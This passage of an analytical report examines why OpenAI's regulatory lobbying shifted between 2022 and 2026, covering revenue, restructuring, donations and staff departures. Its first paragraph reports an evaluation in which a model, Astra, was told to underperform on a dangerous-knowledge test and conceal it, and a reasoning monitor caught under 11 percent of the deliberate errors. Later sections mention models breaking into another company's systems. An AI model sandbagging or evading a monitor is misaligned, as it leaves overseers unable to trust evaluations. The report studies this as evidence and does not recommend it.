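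OpenAI's own results raise doubts about evaluation of any kind. Staff told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this unprompted. It had no evidence that Astra does, and Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests. Still, q in the formula may be falling as models improve. That would weaken the case for a veto and, equally, the case for publishing CAISI's findings and letting customers rely on them.

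OpenAI accepts gates, and its framework has contained one before release and another before further development since 2023. It objects to the government controlling them, and the handling of Astra shows why it matters who does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from 2025, noted that the company had not yet specified its response to a Critical model. OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had done so, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, eleven days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI was therefore deciding what the standard required while trying to meet it. An outside agency could make the same mistake, but it would have less to gain from an early release.

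### What OpenAI's leaders believed

Published documents are imperfect evidence of what a company believes, because it can write them to serve its policy needs. The November 2025 essay on superintelligence, for example, includes the complaint about a 50-state patchwork, although state laws have little to do with its account of the danger. Three days after Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" appeared, Lehane quoted it to Congress. The call was useful to OpenAI's lobbyists, but Pachocki may still have meant it. He also admitted that OpenAI could not fully understand its products and was losing one of its best ways of monitoring them, which a lobbyist would not normally want in print.

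Actions that set a company back are better evidence of what it believes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company that saw the danger only as a useful story would be unlikely to accept these delays and expenses. However, OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, so OpenAI would have needed to reassure customers and legislators even if its leaders privately thought the risk was small.

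Some of the evidence predates OpenAI's commercial interests. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, a remark Blumenthal read to him in 2023. Pachocki recalls spending a night at the office in mid-2023, after the first promising results on reasoning models, wondering how to alert people to what was coming. His account deserves less weight because he gave it three years later. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI, doubted that the company would act on such fears. Private emails or sworn testimony about the decisions of 2025 would be more informative than any of this evidence.

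The evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders feared much the same catastrophes throughout, and that the biggest change was in how near those catastrophes seemed. That change explains OpenAI's support for mandatory rules in 2026 fairly well. It explains much less about 2025, when OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, yet asked for protection from the only frontier safety laws that any American legislature was likely to pass.

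## Whether OpenAI's commercial and political position explains the shifts

OpenAI's leaders feared catastrophe throughout, so fear alone can't explain why the company asked for relief from state laws in 2025. The obvious alternative is its commercial and political position, but that changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that a motive is easy to find for almost any request. Checking the dates is a stricter test, because a motive can't explain a request that came before it.

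### A much larger company

OpenAI often reports its revenue as an annualized figure, the amount it would take in over twelve months at its current pace. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put that figure at about $2 billion for 2023 and more than $20 billion for 2025. By the end of November 2026 it was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

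| | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | About $2 billion | More than $20 billion | About $50 billion |
| Valuation | About $29 billion in the spring | $300 billion in March, $500 billion in October | $1.25 trillion sought from new investors |
| Users | 100 million a week in November | 400 million a week in March, 800 million in October | More than 9 million paying business users as of February |
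| Computing | Runs only on Microsoft's cloud | $500 billion, 10-gigawatt Stargate plan | About $856 billion planned for 2026 through 2030 |
| Corporate form | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Public benefit corporation from October, under the same nonprofit | Unchanged, but preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Main competitors | Google, Anthropic | Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek | Anthropic, Google |
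| Stock market plans | Altman is not interested | Altman calls a listing the most likely path | Confidential filing in June, listing expected in early 2027 |

The business was in more trouble in late 2026 than the table suggests. Annualized revenue had not grown for two months, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's projections. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter. In September the company had set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than expected, and that it had still not completed the smaller round by December 1. Its competitor Anthropic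 had just raised $81 billion by going public.

OpenAI needs this much capital mainly for computing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares the $856 billion plan in OpenAI's July presentation with the roughly $36 billion in revenue the company expected for 2026. Spread evenly over five years, the plan comes to $171 billion a year, nearly five times that revenue. In February, OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same spending. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash over the five years, much less than the planned spending, partly because its partners finance much of the construction.

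Raising money on this scale also changes whom the company answers to. In February 2026, SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon committed $110 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed confidentially that June for a stock market listing. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that the listing might come as early as September. In August, Friar told staff it would happen in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

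Three years earlier, Altman had told an audience in Abu Dhabi that he did not want to take OpenAI public. He expected that a company with superintelligence would have to make decisions most investors would find very strange, and he did not want them to sue him over those decisions. Canceling a profitable release because of a safety test would be such a decision.

### Who can overrule the company

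The nonprofit's board tested its control in November 2023, when it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, lost their seats and later wrote in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

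OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the new corporation and Microsoft about 27 percent, and removed the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI needed to restructure by the end of the year because SoftBank could otherwise have cut its investment. It also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In return, they obtained several promises, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt the release of a model.

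OpenAI therefore accepted a veto over its releases when state officials had some leverage, though its own directors hold that veto. The negotiations also gave it a reason not to antagonize California in the summer of 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. That might help explain why Lehane's letter to Newsom did not oppose the bill by name, but there is no direct evidence for this.

### Loans, electricity and government customers

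The commercial motive is clearest in two chapters of the March 2025 submission that have little to do with safety. In the infrastructure chapter, OpenAI supported government loans, guarantees and tax credits, as well as "offtake", an advance government commitment to buy computing power. In October, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again, about energy. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, and he wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

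| What OpenAI needed | What it asked for in March 2025 | What it added in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for data centers | Loans, guarantees, tax credits and government purchases of computing power | A manufacturing tax credit extended to AI servers and data centers |
| Electricity | A law to speed up power lines and gas pipelines; priority orders for turbines and transformers | 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year; a national reserve of copper and other materials |
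| Permits | Special zones with fewer environmental reviews | Faster permits under the clean air and clean water laws |
| Government customers | Faster security approval and clearances; federal money for custom national security models | More use of AI by federal agencies |

These requests follow closely from OpenAI's plans. It had announced Stargate, its data center program, at the White House in January 2025, and by October it had six sites under way with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity. Lehane estimated that OpenAI's building plans would need about a fifth of the existing American workforce in skilled trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics.

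The request for guarantees became embarrassing nine days after the October letter, when Friar suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. His statement is hard to reconcile with the March submission, in which OpenAI supported guarantees for building AI infrastructure in general. The request in the October letter was narrower, for loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment and materials.

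Lehane also wanted Congress to extend preemption to transmission lines by giving federal energy regulators more power to approve them over states' objections. OpenAI evidently objected to states slowing down its business even when their rules had nothing to do with AI.

In the procurement chapter, OpenAI complained that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It proposed a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, which could include American incorporation and having their own model in the top 20 of a recognized ranking. OpenAI met both. A small firm that builds its product on another company's model would fail the second, however secure its software. OpenAI also wanted quicker facility clearances, which let a company handle classified work, and federal funding for models trained on classified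 data. By August 2025 it had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and was offering ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 a year.

Selling to the government is legitimate, and the government does buy software slowly. But under the submission as a whole, the same government would test OpenAI's models, buy them, help finance the data centers that run them and shield the company from state law. An official who had just committed an agency to ten years of OpenAI's computing power would find it awkward to announce that the company's newest model was dangerous.

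None of this required weak safety rules. A company could want both cheap electricity and a licensing agency, and OpenAI even proposed one new obligation for AI companies in the infrastructure chapter, to provide computing power to public universities. The two chapters show that commercial needs shaped the submission, but not that those needs produced its chapter on preemption.

### The political explanation

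Lehane came close to giving a political explanation in March 2025. "Our work stream is intersecting with where the administration is going," he told Axios, adding that he had been at the White House the week before. The administration wanted an AI strategy about competitiveness and national security, and OpenAI submitted one that opens with a quotation from Trump's executive order on American dominance.

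OpenAI's leaders also gave money. Altman donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports the president, in addition to their donations to Leading the Future.

But OpenAI had started to build a bigger political operation well before the election. Its reported federal lobbying spending rose nearly sevenfold, from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, though that was still small next to the more than $24 million Meta spent in 2024. Lehane, a Democrat who had worked in the Clinton White House and run policy at Airbnb, joined in 2024, while Biden was president, and took over global affairs that year. OpenAI later aimed his work at a Republican administration. His hiring is consistent with a company preparing for a fight over regulation with whoever held office.

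The moratorium's defeat suggests a second political explanation for the shift. Outside a budget bill, legislation usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans had 53. After the 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 and another failure that December, anyone who wanted preemption needed Democrats, who would not override state safety laws without getting something in return. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI offered them audits, incident reports and mandatory testing, and a company that cared only about preemption might have made the same offer.

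OpenAI was also preparing for Democrats to gain power. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company hired three people to work on state policy in September 2026. One was Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. Another had worked for the Republican speaker of the Georgia House. VandeHei and Allen reported that Meta, too, was strengthening its ties with Democrats before the midterms. Lehane told them that Election Day was an "electoral portal from one era to the next". He also hoped to influence the 2028 presidential candidates.

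### What the people who left said

Staff turnover could also have changed OpenAI's policy. The company lost many of its best-known safety and policy researchers in 2024, and some of them accused it of putting its business first.

Jan Leike and Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's team working on how to control superintelligent AI, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike's complaint was about how the company used its resources and does not show what OpenAI told legislators.

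In their letter about SB 1047, Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that an actual law had been proposed. Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, was less hostile. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He wanted to publish more freely and thought it was hard to be impartial about a company while working for it.

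Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, made the accusation most closely related to lobbying. WIRED reported that he told colleagues the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Kwon replied in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was also the company putting AI into the world. That is a reasonable role for a policy department, but a worrying one for a research team whose findings legislators might want to rely on.

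The departures probably made it easier for OpenAI to send the 2025 submission, since fewer people inside the company would have objected. But they do not explain the whole pattern. OpenAI lobbied Brussels in 2022, when nearly all of these people still worked at the company, and it asked for mandatory rules in 2026 even though the people who left had not returned.

### Checking the dates

The commercial and political explanations do well at different times.

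| What OpenAI did | Does its commercial position explain it? | Does American politics explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022: asks EU officials not to treat GPT-3 as high-risk by default | Yes; the duties would have fallen on its main product | No; the law was European |
| May 2023: proposes licenses for future models | Partly; the plan spared its existing products | Yes; senators were eager to regulate |
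| August 2024: opposes SB 1047 | Yes; the bill would have bound its next models | Not through Trump, who was out of office |
| January to March 2025: asks for preemption in return for voluntary testing | Partly; it had the same interest a year earlier | Yes; the proposals suited the new administration |
| June 2026: asks for mandatory federal rules | Only if those rules cost less than the alternatives | Partly; preemption now needed Democratic votes |
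| August 2026: asks California to extend SB 53 | Partly; it had a reputation to repair after the break-in | Weakly; the White House opposed burdensome state laws |
| November 2026: proposes limits on superintelligence | Doubtful; it was trying to raise money | Yes; Democrats had just won the midterms |

OpenAI tried to narrow the EU's AI Act in 2022, when it was still a draft, and opposed SB 1047 in 2024, days before it passed. Both happened before Trump returned to office, so his return cannot be the reason OpenAI resists binding rules. A commercial motive explains both, and also why OpenAI could propose licenses in 2023. Supporting a licensing agency that Congress has not begun to design costs a company almost nothing, while a bill that is about to pass could cost it money within months.

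Politics explains the form of the 2025 requests better than OpenAI's computing costs do. Kwon asked for a federal framework in August 2024, and in January 2025 the company proposed making federal testing voluntary. OpenAI already had those costs in August, but the election took place between the two proposals. OpenAI may have changed its mind to please Trump, or it may have wanted voluntary rules in 2024 and waited for a government that would listen.

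### Asking for rules with more money at stake

A simple financial motive does not easily explain OpenAI's position in 2026. If the company resisted rules because they threatened its revenue, it should have resisted harder when annualized revenue was $50 billion than when it was $2 billion. Instead, it asked Congress for mandatory rules in the same month that it filed to go public.

A better commercial account distinguishes between two costs. One is the cost of audits, reports and tests, which is roughly the same however much a company sells. If it were $100 million a year, it would have been 5 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2023 and 0.2 percent in November 2026. It would be about 17 percent of Larkfield's annual revenue of $600 million.

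The cost of waiting grows with the business. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by a tenth and a regulator holds it back for 60 days:

cost of delay = annual revenue × 0.10 × 60/365

For OpenAI, this comes to about $33 million in 2023 and about $820 million in late 2026, not counting customers who switch to Anthropic in the meantime. As OpenAI grew, paperwork became cheap for it and a government veto became very expensive. In June, OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluations with a deadline and no power for the evaluator to block a release, which is what a company looking only at these costs would propose.

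This account fits the blueprint closely, but it was easy to construct after the fact. Anthropic's behavior also counts against it. Anthropic had filed to go public before OpenAI did, had overtaken it on revenue and would have lost at least as much from a delayed release, yet it proposed that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's reputation for caution may help it sell to businesses, which would give it a commercial reason for the proposal. Still, the two companies had similar financial interests and disagreed about the veto, so those interests alone did not determine their positions.

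Public trust is another possible motive. OpenAI now makes most of its money from businesses, according to Landymore, and a bank that lets AI agents into its systems wants someone other than the seller to vouch for them. That need became urgent after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in late July, and it probably explains some of the August request to California. The break-in can't explain the blueprint, which OpenAI published in June.

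Fear of lawsuits has the same timing problem as an explanation, and the blueprint would give OpenAI little protection from them. Following a federal standard would help a company argue in court that it had been careful. But OpenAI rejected blanket legal protection in the blueprint, and the published CAISI findings would help injured customers sue. A company mainly worried about liability would have kept asking for the protections OpenAI requested in 2025.

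The proposals for slowing down are the hardest to explain by commercial interest. Landymore reports that fear of a regulatory crackdown was already pulling down AI stocks after the midterms. On November 30, while OpenAI's funding round was still open, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become, which was bad timing for raising money.

One cynical reply is that an agreed slowdown would suit a company that is losing ground and running through cash, because its competitors would have to slow down too. OpenAI's July plan to spend more on computing than it had told investors in February counts against this, though the plan predates the stalled fundraising. Another cynical reply is that investors may not expect such proposals to change much, so a company would risk little by making one. When Amodei called for pacing in November, the investment firm Wedbush expected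 little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or need for computing power, EconoTimes reported.

Real alarm explains the same proposals without assuming that investors are indifferent. It also explains why OpenAI gave up weeks of training in the summer, a bigger sacrifice than publishing a blog post. But alarm alone does not explain why OpenAI did not ask for an outside body that could veto a release. Someone frightened of the next model, and aware that competitors might cut corners, has a strong reason to want one. The explanation must also include either a low opinion of government testers or the $820 million.

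### OpenAI's own explanation

Lehane attributes the shifts to advances in the technology. He told VandeHei and Allen that OpenAI's policy priorities and its urgency on frontier safety were "about meeting the moment in response to the rapidly advancing capabilities".

This explanation is credible for 2026. OpenAI's models had become good enough at hacking to break into another company by accident, and its requests became stricter over the same months. The explanation fits the period from May 2023 to March 2025 poorly. Capabilities also advanced rapidly then, from GPT-4 to models that reason through problems, but OpenAI moved from supporting licenses to supporting voluntary tests. At the time, Lehane gave Axios other reasons: the administration's direction, a change in the public mood and the company's growing comfort with its own products. He may have been right both times about what was driving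 the policy.

The timing of the latest proposals also suggests more than one motive. Lehane's team had been collecting them since August, soon after the break-in, and planned to release them right after the midterms. If OpenAI had based the timing on capabilities alone, it would have had no reason to hold any back for an election. But it did publish some in September and October, and Congress was too busy campaigning to pass any then.

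A stock market listing should produce better evidence. OpenAI will have to publish audited accounts and a prospectus explaining how regulation could harm its business, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. Legislators can then compare what the company tells shareholders about a federal veto with what it has told Congress.
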